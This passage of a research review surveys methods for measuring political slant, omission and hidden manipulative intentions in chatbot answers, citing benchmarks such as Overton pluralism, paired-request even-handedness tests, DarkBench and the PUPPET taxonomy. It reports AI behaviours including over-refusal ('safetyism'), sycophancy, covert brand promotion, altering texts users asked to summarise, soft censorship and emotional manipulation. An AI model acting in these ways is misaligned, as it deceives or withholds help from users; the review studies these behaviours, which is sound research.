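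The word counts treat both a half-sentence brush-off and a careful reply as dismissal, although the difference matters for persuasion. The list can also make it hard to separate a rebuttal from an argument. For example, "Children can still express themselves using other means" is a listed point for keeping uniforms, so the sentence about art and sport dismisses one key point and asserts another.

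### What survives in a short answer

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compare a model's answers at the four caps from 50 to 200 words to find out which arguments it treats as essential, since a short answer has room for only some of them. A key point is *core* for a model if at least half of its answers at every one of these caps (three out of five) assert it. It is *contextual* if it reaches that level at some caps but not others, *marginal* if it appears occasionally but never reaches that level, and *absent* if it never appears. The researchers left out the 1,000-word cap because every model wrote more with it than with no cap.

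Depending on the model, between 13 and 22 percent of the key points were core, and between 26 and 35 percent were absent, meaning that the model never asserted them in 20 attempts. The size of the core largely reflects a model's consistency, so a small core does not by itself show that the model is selective. Models whose key points varied more from run to run tended to have fewer core points (rank correlation −0.85).

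### What the eight models emphasised

Even when allowed 1,000 words, no model covered more than 58.4 percent of the key points. Much of the difference between models came from length. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 words and Grok 4 averaged 280, and Claude's coverage was 8.7 percentage points higher. Among answers of 300 to 500 words, all eight models covered between 41 and 50 percent of the key points. Without a limit, the models averaged 181 to 441 words, so a typical answer probably leaves out at least half of the key points. This is not necessarily a fault, since a short answer that named ten considerations could not develop any of them.

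To test whether the omissions favour one side across topics, the researchers had two language models place each topic on a social axis, from libertarian (personal autonomy) to authoritarian (order, tradition and collective rules), and on an economic axis, from left to right. They kept only the labels on which both models agreed and checked these by hand. Nineteen topics bear on the social axis and nine on the economic one. A model's *tilt* is positive if the model favours the libertarian or left side. The lists of key points are slightly uneven, so a model that treated all points alike would have a tilt of 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on the economic one.

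| Measure | Social axis: mean (range) | Economic axis: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt in priority (core points weigh most) | 0.30 (0.24 to 0.36) | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.24) |
| Tilt in space | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.32) | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.44) |
| Answers opening with a libertarian or left argument | 62.5% (55.1 to 67.6) | 57.3% (52.3 to 61.1) |
| Assertion asymmetry | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

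Every model tilted libertarian and left in coverage, priority and space. Grok 4 tilted least on the economic axis, where its coverage fell just below the baseline and its priority tilt was barely above it. The models also dismissed 9.6 percent of the authoritarian arguments they opened with, compared with 2.0 percent of the libertarian ones.

The social result is firmer than the economic one, partly because it rests on more topics. The libertarian side also supports the proposal in ten of the 19 social topics, so a general habit of favouring proposals would hardly affect the social score. On the economic axis, the left supports the proposal in six of nine topics, so a model with no political preference that always began with the case for the proposal would open with a left argument 67 percent of the time. The observed 57 percent is therefore weak evidence of a lean, and the same habit could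 inflate the economic tilt in how much space each side gets. Three of those six proposals are for subsidies to journalism, space exploration and vocational education, so a paragraph praising space science counts as left-wing emphasis.

The social label also needs careful interpretation. Abolishing the right to bear arms counts as authoritarian, so a model that emphasises gun deaths scores as less libertarian. An average across such topics does not match any party's programme.

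The judge agreed closely with the two human annotators overall, but "dismissed" was a harder verdict than the others. When the judge chose it, the two annotators agreed with the judge on 80 and 82 percent of the items, and with each other on 78 percent. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which tests models on viewpoints from online debates, also reports that models misclassify concessive structures, where a writer grants a point before qualifying it. Assertion asymmetry therefore depends on the least reliable label. For the word roles, the annotators approved the judge's labels on 88 to 89 percent of sentences, but reviewing finished labels is an easier test than assigning their own.

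Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not test effects on readers, so their study does not show whether a reader's belief changes when one side receives 63 percent of the argument, or whether it matters which side comes first. The closed models they tested were older releases, including GPT-4o, and the tilts may be larger or smaller in newer versions.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

A debater's list may leave out what ordinary people think about a question. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from people's own views instead. An answer is Overton-pluralistic if it presents every position in the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as reasonable.

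The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4:

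Overton coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found

The models' average score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.39, ranging from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. An answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would score 0.17. If a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it, the score would be 0.69, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were not adequately represented in any answer.

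Every group counts equally in these scores, whatever its size. A second version weights each group by its share of the participants, which can change the result a lot. On gun control, the algorithm found six groups. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one with 61 percent of participants and the other with 5 percent, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none. On the death penalty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of nine groups, but these contained only 3 percent of participants.

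The weighted scores averaged 0.48. A model that covered only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. The answers may still have included majority views, because people in a large group agree on the conclusion but differ over the reasons, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. The groups also overlap, since people approved 85 percent of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups.

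To save the cost of new surveys, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings from their written views and their ratings of other answers. Its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.88. On the 15 political questions, it scored Grok 4 at 0.35, GPT-5.1 at 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.19. These scores are less reliable than the survey results, because the predictor had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, nearly half of that model's actual score on those questions.

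Feeling represented is different from being well informed. A participant can recognise their own opinion in an answer that omits the best argument against it, and rate the answer highly. Another may find all of their reasons in an answer but rate it low because its conclusion goes the other way. The survey is good evidence of whose views an answer acknowledges, but the key-point method is better for finding missing arguments.

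Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, took their viewpoints from about 1,200 threads on the forum site Reddit. They split the comments into single claims, grouped claims that make the same point, and had an LLM judge check which groups a model's output covers. This captures considerations that a debater might not think of, but Reddit's users are not representative of the public. The matching was also less reliable. In replies to reviewers of an earlier version, Mundada and colleagues reported that people agreed with the judge on 80 percent of 100 pairs. The judge had labelled half of those pairs as matches, so chance agreement was 50 percent and kappa, which corrects for chance, was about 0.6. In most of the errors, the judge accepted a related but different opinion as a match.

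A reviewer asked whether people would perceive the higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The researchers had not tested this, and replied that a person would have to know all the viewpoints to judge. Enke's participants had the same difficulty with the numbers they did not see. This difficulty is a good reason to measure omissions against a list instead of relying on readers to notice them.

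Coverage also rewards an answer for including more, whether or not the additions are sensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing it with a second measure, *validity*:

coverage = views in both the answer and the reference list ÷ views in the reference list

validity = views in both the answer and the reference list ÷ views in the answer

If the 100-word answer above had added two points that nobody seriously holds to its three listed ones, its coverage would still be 3 of 8, but its validity would be 3 of 5. A low validity score may also mean that the list is incomplete, so the score depends on who drew up and checked the list.

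### When equal space is the wrong standard

Each of these measures compares an answer with a standard for what it should contain. The ArgKP lists have roughly equal numbers of points for each side, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan in effect treat equal emphasis as neutral. But the evidence for the two sides is often unequal. The researchers' instructions to the judge include an invented answer that mentions the claim that capital punishment deters serious crime, but says the evidence for this is "weak and inconsistent". Their method counts that sentence as dismissing an argument for the death penalty, and so as contributing to a libertarian tilt. If the evidence is weak, the sentence is accurate, and an answer that just said capital punishment deters serious crime would mislead.

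Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge that they measure emphasis, not whether the emphasised arguments are sound. Their main finding may therefore arise because the models lean libertarian or because the authoritarian arguments on these topics are weaker on average. Their data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, although it would be surprising if argument quality explained the whole pattern on questions that depend so much on values, such as flag burning and priestly celibacy.

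Treating unequal cases equally is called *false balance*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which introduced Overton pluralism for language models, warns that a badly defined Overton window could produce it. There are at least four standards for deciding what share of an answer each side should have, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same text.

In the invented answer, 63 percent of the argument supports the proposal. Suppose that 90 percent of the relevant experts and 40 percent of the public support it, and that a careful review would give the supporting arguments three-quarters of the total weight.

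| Standard | Fair share for the supporting side | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 50% | 13 points too favourable |
| Expert opinion | 90% | 27 points too unfavourable |
| Public opinion | 40% | 23 points too favourable |
| Strength of evidence | 75% | 12 points too unfavourable |

If only asserted points count, the supporting side has 76 percent, and the answer almost exactly meets the standard of evidence. A researcher who reported that the answer was "biased" would therefore have chosen a standard and decided how to treat dismissed points before measuring anything.

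*Equal share* suits disagreements about values. No study can settle whether the state may ever execute a murderer, and a chatbot that gave one answer most of the space would be taking a side. An auditor who uses this standard doesn't have to decide who is right, but still has to decide what counts as a side. On nuclear weapons, equal space for each key point gives abolition two-thirds of the space, while equal space for each side gives it half. The unweighted Overton score has the same problem with more than two viewpoints, because splitting one camp into two groups makes it count twice. On a question about firing government workers, the algorithm found 19 groups.

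Under the *expert opinion* standard, an answer is biased if it gives a fringe position as much space as the view of most specialists. This works well for questions that specialists study, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease, but badly for the value judgments mixed in with them. Economists can estimate how a rent ceiling affects housing supply, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a tenant's security against an owner's income. The space also can't be divided in strict proportion to expert support. If 95 percent of experts agree, the dissenters would get five words in a 100-word answer, too few to explain why they disagree.

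The *public opinion* standard is closest to the weighted Overton score, which gives more credit for covering common views but doesn't require the space each view gets to match its popularity. By this standard, an answer that neglects what most people think is biased even if specialists would approve of it. The result depends on which public one asks, so the same text could be balanced in one country and slanted in another. The standard would also give space to widespread factual mistakes, and it would have given very little to many reforms that later became popular.

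*Strength of evidence* handles the deterrence example best, and it explains why dismissing the flat Earth is not one-sided. But somebody has to weigh the evidence, and the two sides often disagree about how to weigh it. If a language model weighed it, any lean it shared with the models under test would not show up in the results. Even apparently simple facts can depend on whose authority one accepts. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from the database Wikidata, and none reliably acknowledged the dispute.

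The definition behind the Overton benchmark combines two of these standards. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would accept it. A popular belief can therefore qualify with no evidence behind it. The benchmark finds viewpoints only through participants' statements and votes, so it has no step that removes such beliefs. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing questions about values and avoiding those that call for factual recall. This is sensible, but it means that their scores have little bearing on factual disputes.

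A better approach would apply different standards to the empirical and moral parts of a question. In an answer about capital punishment, the emphasis should follow the evidence on whether executions deter crime, but equal treatment is easier to defend on the moral question of whether execution is a proportionate punishment. The key-point method could allow this, because the judge gives a separate verdict on each point and a researcher could weight the factual points by their support. People would still disagree about some of the weights, but they could see which ones changed the result.

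Some comparisons don't require choosing a standard. Mundada and colleagues asked models questions with and without stating the user's own belief, and found that coverage fell when the belief was stated. The reviewers' summaries describe this loss as suppression of opposing views. Revealing one user's belief does not change the evidence, expert opinion or public opinion, so none of the four standards can justify the change in the answers. This test would miss a slant that is the same in both conditions. Detecting one requires a different comparison, such as asking a model to argue each side of the same question in turn.

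## Measuring slant by comparing answers and asking readers

Someone has to draw up a list of key points for every topic, and other people can dispute what belongs on it. Researchers can do without a list by comparing an answer with another from the same model or a different one, or by asking readers whether the answer is slanted.

### Asking for each side in turn

Anthropic tests its models with pairs of requests that take opposite political positions on the same topic. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. The pairs cover nine types of task, including arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence and telling a funny story. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, even if everything in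 both texts is true.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* sets out the grading rules. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better or the two are similarly helpful. For arguments it considers evidence and persuasiveness, and for stories it considers originality and execution. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 0.5:

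even-handedness = pairs judged similarly helpful ÷ all pairs

The judge also rates each answer separately for refusal and for hedging. The hedging scale runs from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, an answer so full of caveats that its position is hard to make out.

This score does not show the direction of a slant. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent, so about 68 of its 1,350 pairs were uneven. The score would be the same if the conservative request got the worse answer in all 68, a small but consistent slant, or if each side got the worse answer 34 times, which would be no slant. Averaging refusals over each pair hides the direction in the same way. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies Anthropic's rules to prompts in different languages, keeps the direction by subtracting the refusal and hedging scores for the "pro" request from those for the "con" request.

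*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used Anthropic's judging instructions on newer models.

| Company | Anthropic, November 2025 | Consistency training study, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
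| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | |
| DeepSeek | | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 82% |

The two columns come from separate evaluations, so differences in set-up could explain part of Grok's fall. Set-up also differed within the first column. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

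Judges also disagree about what counts as even-handed. On a sample of 250 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 92 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55, because most pairs are even-handed and the judges would often agree by chance. Human graders agreed with each other on 85 percent of pairs in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was only a remark that the issue was complex, not what the user had asked for. Claude marked such pairs as failures, which seems right, since a user who wanted an argument did not get one.

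### OpenAI's five versions of a question

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country is being invaded. OpenAI uses its model GPT-5 thinking to score each answer from 0 to 1 against written criteria, with 0 as the ideal. Comparing the answers directly would be unfair because the five questions often ask for different things.

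The criteria cover five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint as illegitimate
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- *asymmetric coverage*, which means emphasising one legitimate perspective or omitting others when the user has not asked for one side
- refusing a political question without good reason

Asymmetric coverage is close to this report's definition of a one-sided answer, and OpenAI found that it was among the three most common forms of bias. But the judge has no list of arguments for each topic, so it has to identify the missing perspective itself.

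The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. These numbers have no natural unit, and even OpenAI's own model answers did not score zero. Comparing versions of a question is more informative. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias, while charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

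OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still hold. The test also excludes answers that use web search, where the choice of sources could add its own slant.

Both companies used their own models to judge their own products. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall objects that a model may be unable to detect a bias it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades itself. Anthropic's results partly address the first objection. Its judge ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above Claude, and using GPT-5 as the judge gave broadly similar scores (a correlation of 0.86 across models). Simple favouritism is therefore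 unlikely, but comparing the two judges would not reveal a bias that Claude and GPT-5 share.

Developers may also train models specifically to do well on these tests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes training a model to treat opposed requests alike, which raised its even-handedness from 82 to 98 percent. This may well help people who ask for essays, but the improvement might not carry over to people who ask for advice.

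### Arguing a side and giving advice

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's leaning on a question carries over to other conversations. They used six models and 220 contested questions on subjects from public policy to software design. First they made each model choose a side six times per question to find out which way it leaned. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for each side, to discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, and to advise a user who faced the decision personally.

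One question was whether a small team should use REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. The model Qwen3.8-27B chose REST. It wrote a strong case for GraphQL on request, but when a user who leaned towards GraphQL wanted help deciding, it argued for REST.

Two LLM judges scored each answer from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score means the answer favours the side the model had chosen. Each question has two scores: *a*, when the prompt favours the model's side, and *b*, when it favours the other side.

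own influence = (a + b) ÷ 2

ask influence = (a − b) ÷ 2

A model whose answers fully support whichever side the user names scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A second model that scores +3 with a user who agrees with it and +1 with a user who disagrees has an own influence of 2 and an ask influence of 1.

When asked to argue a side, all six models were close to the first pattern, with an average ask influence of 3.87 and almost no influence from their own side. They differed much more when the user wanted help with a decision. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok 4.6 moved towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. Across all subjects, when the user only discussed a question, 46 percent of replies one-sidedly criticised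 the user's position if the model had chosen the other side, compared with 16 percent if it had chosen the same side.

A good score on paired essays is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot gives advice. Anthropic's test includes opinion questions ("would you support…"), but the headline score averages them with essays and funny stories, so a problem confined to advice could easily go unnoticed.

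In an early attempt to label chatbots' replies to opinionated users, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) sent 333 opinions adapted from tweets to five chatbots and labelled each reply AGREE, DISAGREE or OTHER. On average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22. But if a chatbot agrees with a user who worries about climate change, one cannot tell from the label whether the cause is sycophancy, a fixed slant or the science itself. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) comes closer to measuring one-sidedness, with a scale on which an answer gets a 1 or a 5 if it presents one side without mentioning opposing views.

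### Readers as judges

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, asked members of the American public to judge the slant of chatbot answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people the answers in pairs, without naming the models. The study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, about 18 per person, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

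*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in those of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest.

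Readers placed on the left one answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer recommended abolishing the death penalty because execution allows no second chance, and it did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Anyone familiar with the debate, as most Americans probably are, can easily see these omissions.

The researchers repeated the survey in late summer 2025. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that participants rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, with Grok the furthest left. Democrats again saw less slant than Republicans, but they still saw a leftward slant in three of the five models shown. Party loyalty alone would not explain this, because it would give Democrats little reason to object to answers from their own side. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

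The agreement between parties is good evidence that readers noticed something in the text, but it doesn't show what they noticed. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants found the answers less biased. These answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful consideration" more often, and some also gave better arguments for both sides, as a Google model's did on the death penalty. A reader who responds mainly to the cautious words could rate an answer as neutral even if it omits an important argument. Harrison reports that Hall accepts a related limitation, that answers which seem neutral may be factually wrong and accurate ones may seem slanted.

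### Changing one feature of the question

Researchers can look for a slant unrelated to left-right politics by changing one feature of a question that should matter little or not at all, and seeing whether the answer changes. Opposed requests and partisan readers are unlikely to reveal this kind of slant.

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested chatbots' policy advice in this way. In one of their examples, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already in force and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

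The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind by combining four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent in one-point steps, and presented the plan at each step both as a new proposal and as an existing policy. This produced 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 answers from six chatbots. About 70 percent of the answers recommended going ahead when the plan was an existing policy, compared with only about 34 percent when it was a new proposal. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 percent of the variation, so the tendency was widely shared.

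ScholarPeer also gives an odds ratio of 7.5. The two percentages alone give a smaller one:

(0.70 ÷ 0.30) ÷ (0.34 ÷ 0.66) = about 4.5

The published figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario, and such models tend to produce larger ratios. The percentages are easier to interpret.

Some of this preference may be reasonable, because repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own, and a government's decision to adopt it is weak evidence that somebody found it worthwhile. But those considerations would have to be very strong to justify doubling the rate of approval, and the prompts gave no information about them. The researchers also found no strong sign of the effect in advice on recipes or home heating. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case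 for doing something new.

Wording can change a chatbot's advice even when the facts are the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) applies the idea behind Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment to seven models, stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The category of the recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of cases, although reversals from yes to no were rare.

Researchers' own instructions can have a similar effect. In 2026 the Washington Post reported that GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80 percent of its answers to political questions. The newspaper had limited answers to 30 words and specified a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test and removes these conditions step by step.

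| Condition | GPT-5.5: left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8: left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions excluded | 15.8% | 0% |

The first three rows show how much a word limit and a few style rules can affect the result. The last row instead changes the questions, keeping only those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, whether the United States should conquer new territory. The restriction is sensible, but it uses public opinion to decide which questions count as contested.

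Of the remaining GPT-5.5 answers, 81.1 percent included arguments from both sides, but 72.6 percent favored the left at least somewhat.

### Looking for what is missing

To show that an answer leaves something out, a researcher needs another text that contains it. For topics that a government censors, that text can be an answer from a model made in another country. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a broad range of political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. They distinguished *hard censorship*, such as refusals and error messages, from *soft censorship*, where an answer omits or plays down key elements.

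Both kinds occurred in models from all the regions, mostly in ways that matched the provider's domestic audience. A model typically showed one kind, rarely both. Counting only refusals would therefore miss models that answer every question but leave out the awkward parts.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, compared the model's final answers with the reasoning it writes out first. Only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply. But the answers often left out content that had appeared in the reasoning, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people. Some loss is expected because an answer is normally shorter than the reasoning behind it, so the concentration of omissions in responses to these prompts is better evidence of suppression than the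 omissions alone.

Researchers can also compare a model's answers in different languages. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models deflected in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. They sent users to official channels or qualified the answer so heavily that it was of little help, rather than refusing. The models could evidently have answered more directly in Chinese, since they did so in English.

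These comparisons work only if at least one of the texts compared contains the missing material. In the survey by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, nearly a third of viewpoints were not adequately represented by any of eight models, so comparing those models with one another would not have revealed the gap.

### When the methods disagree

Different methods have produced very different results for Grok. Anthropic's test with paired requests gave Grok 4 a score of 96 percent for even-handedness. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured which arguments it emphasised and found that it tilted left less than the other seven models on economic questions. American readers in the late summer of 2025 rated Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models. The questions differed, and the exact versions of Grok may have too, so the results could all be correct. For example, a model can write equally good essays for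 both sides on request and still recommend the left-wing option when someone asks what the country should do.

The same can happen with a single subject. Suppose a chatbot writes one essay for school uniforms, about bullying and equality, and one against, about self-expression and the time teachers spend on enforcement. The essays are equally good, so the pair counts as even-handed, but neither mentions that uniforms cost money. If other chatbots omit the cost too, comparing models won't reveal the omission. Checking the essays against a list of key points that includes cost will.

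Now a head teacher whose school already has uniforms asks for advice, and the chatbot presents the same four points and recommends keeping the uniforms. Readers rate this answer from −2 (slanted against uniforms) to +2 (slanted in favour). If supporters of uniforms all give it 0 and opponents all give it +1, the same answer averages +0.5 on a panel with equal numbers of each and +0.2 on a panel with 80 percent supporters. If the chatbot also advises a school without uniforms not to introduce them, the bias that opponents saw as favouring uniforms is a bias towards leaving things as they are.

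## Labelling and detecting hidden intentions

A sponsored chatbot and an unsponsored one can praise school uniforms in the same words. To label an answer as having a hidden intention, a researcher must either know the chatbot's instructions or infer an aim from the text.

Researchers who write a chatbot's instructions themselves know whether it has a hidden aim, but its answers may differ from those of real products. Researchers who study a deployed chatbot get real answers but usually cannot see its instructions. Knowing the instructions is still not enough to label each answer, because a chatbot told to favour uniforms may give an ordinary answer about washing them.

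### Ten categories and their supposed aims

Srivastav and colleagues divide hidden intentions into ten categories, based on social-science research on influence, and assign an aim to each.

| Category | What the answer does | Aim assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges or equivocates on a difficult question | Avoid accountability while steering the user's interpretation |
| Authority bias | Claims expertise, sometimes with fake citations | Make users comply and check less |
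| Safetyism | Refuses legitimate questions or moralises about them | Protect an institution from risk by limiting discussion |
| Simulated consensus | Invents agreement ("most people think") | Put social pressure on the user |
| Unsafe coding practices | Supplies insecure or outdated code | Put speed and convenience before security |
| Commercial manipulation | Promotes a product without disclosing an interest | Shape purchases while appearing neutral |
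| Political manipulation | Favours an ideology and plays down opposing views | Influence political attitudes |
| Selective personalisation | Mirrors and flatters the user's beliefs | Keep the user engaged |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses fear, guilt or artificial closeness | Bypass rational scrutiny |
| Disinformation and bias | States false or skewed information confidently | Shape beliefs and decisions |

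The aims in the last column are part of the definitions, not something Srivastav and colleagues discovered in the models. Some fit much better than others. Commercial manipulation fits well because somebody profits from the recommendation and has a reason not to mention it.

Insecure code is the least convincing entry in the list of hidden intentions. A model may copy an outdated encryption method because its training text contained many old tutorials. "Speed before security" describes the resulting code, but it's possible that nobody intended that result. The label would be justified if an operator had told the model to weaken the code, or perhaps if training had rewarded quick solutions over safe ones.

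Excessive caution is a borderline case. A company wants to avoid bad publicity, and its training may well make the model refuse too much. But the user can see the refusal, and the model may refuse simply because it has misclassified the question as dangerous. The disinformation category has a similar problem because it also covers ordinary mistakes stated with confidence.

To show that these behaviours occur in existing models, Srivastav and colleagues wrote five prompts for each category and tested them on three models, using different models for different categories. Three annotators found at least one example from every model. Because the prompts were likely to elicit the behaviour, the results show that it occurs but not how common it is.

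Some of the examples are open to other explanations. A user who wanted a practical, cheap and sturdy car asked a very small DeepSeek model whether it would recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng, and the model wrote about "Cheapskate Chevrolet". Srivastav and colleagues interpret this as subtle disparagement of one brand, but the user had asked for something cheap, so a weak model may just have garbled the question. In another example, a model refused to discuss weaknesses in banks' two-factor authentication, the extra login check many banks require. The researchers had screened the prompts for this category with two moderation tools, and other models answered the question, so the refusal looks excessive, but it is not evidence that the reason was to protect the company's reputation.

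### Tactics, incentives and sales talk

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, keep the means of influence apart from its purpose. Their taxonomy, PUPPET, has 17 tactics:

- eight emotional ones: fear, guilt, shame, flattery, anger, hope, pity and gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions)
- four that work on attention: defaults, gain or loss framing, scarcity, and asking for a small commitment first
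- five that work through social norms: pressure from peers, authority, popularity, group loyalty and prestige

The taxonomy also lists five hidden incentives: making users dependent, putting productivity before well-being, extracting personal data, selling something and influencing what users believe. A chatbot could use flattery for any of these. Each incentive has a prosocial counterpart, and Shen and colleagues treat whether influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions.

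This separation improves on the ten categories, where a single label such as "emotional manipulation" covers both the technique and the aim. But many of the tactics are also part of good advice. The example for authority is a sentence saying that leading Harvard researchers found an approach most effective. If they did find that, an honest chatbot should probably mention it. An annotator can therefore use a list of tactics to find passages worth checking, but not to determine whether the chatbot has a hidden aim.

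Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, start from "dark patterns", a term for designs that push users to act against their own intentions, often for profit. They put 660 prompts to 14 models and had three LLM judges look for six patterns:

- *brand bias*, which favours the developer's own products
- *user retention*, which fosters a sense of friendship
- *sycophancy*
- *anthropomorphization*, where the chatbot presents itself as a person
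- *harmful generation*
- *sneaking*, which changes the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased or summarised

The judges found the pattern in 48 percent of conversations on average, with rates ranging from 13 percent for sycophancy to 79 percent for sneaking. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to elicit these patterns, so the figures are not estimates of how common they are in everyday use. The researchers also left out the private system prompts of commercial chatbots, where an operator would most easily put a hidden aim.

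Some of the six patterns are more hidden than others. A model that ranks its own maker's products first may well serve an undisclosed interest. Writing an essay on the health benefits of starvation diets is dangerous, but the user who requested it knows what they asked for. The user retention prompts come from people who say they want friendship or emotional support, so a kind reply can count as a dark pattern.

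In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) generated conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user on subjects such as consumer advice, personal advice and controversial propositions. They asked the chatbot either to use manipulation tactics, to persuade the user towards a goal, or simply to be helpful. Annotators can therefore compare texts written under different known instructions, which DarkBench does not allow. They still have to read the texts, however, because according to Shen and colleagues the conversations often contain manipulation even when the prompt seems benign.

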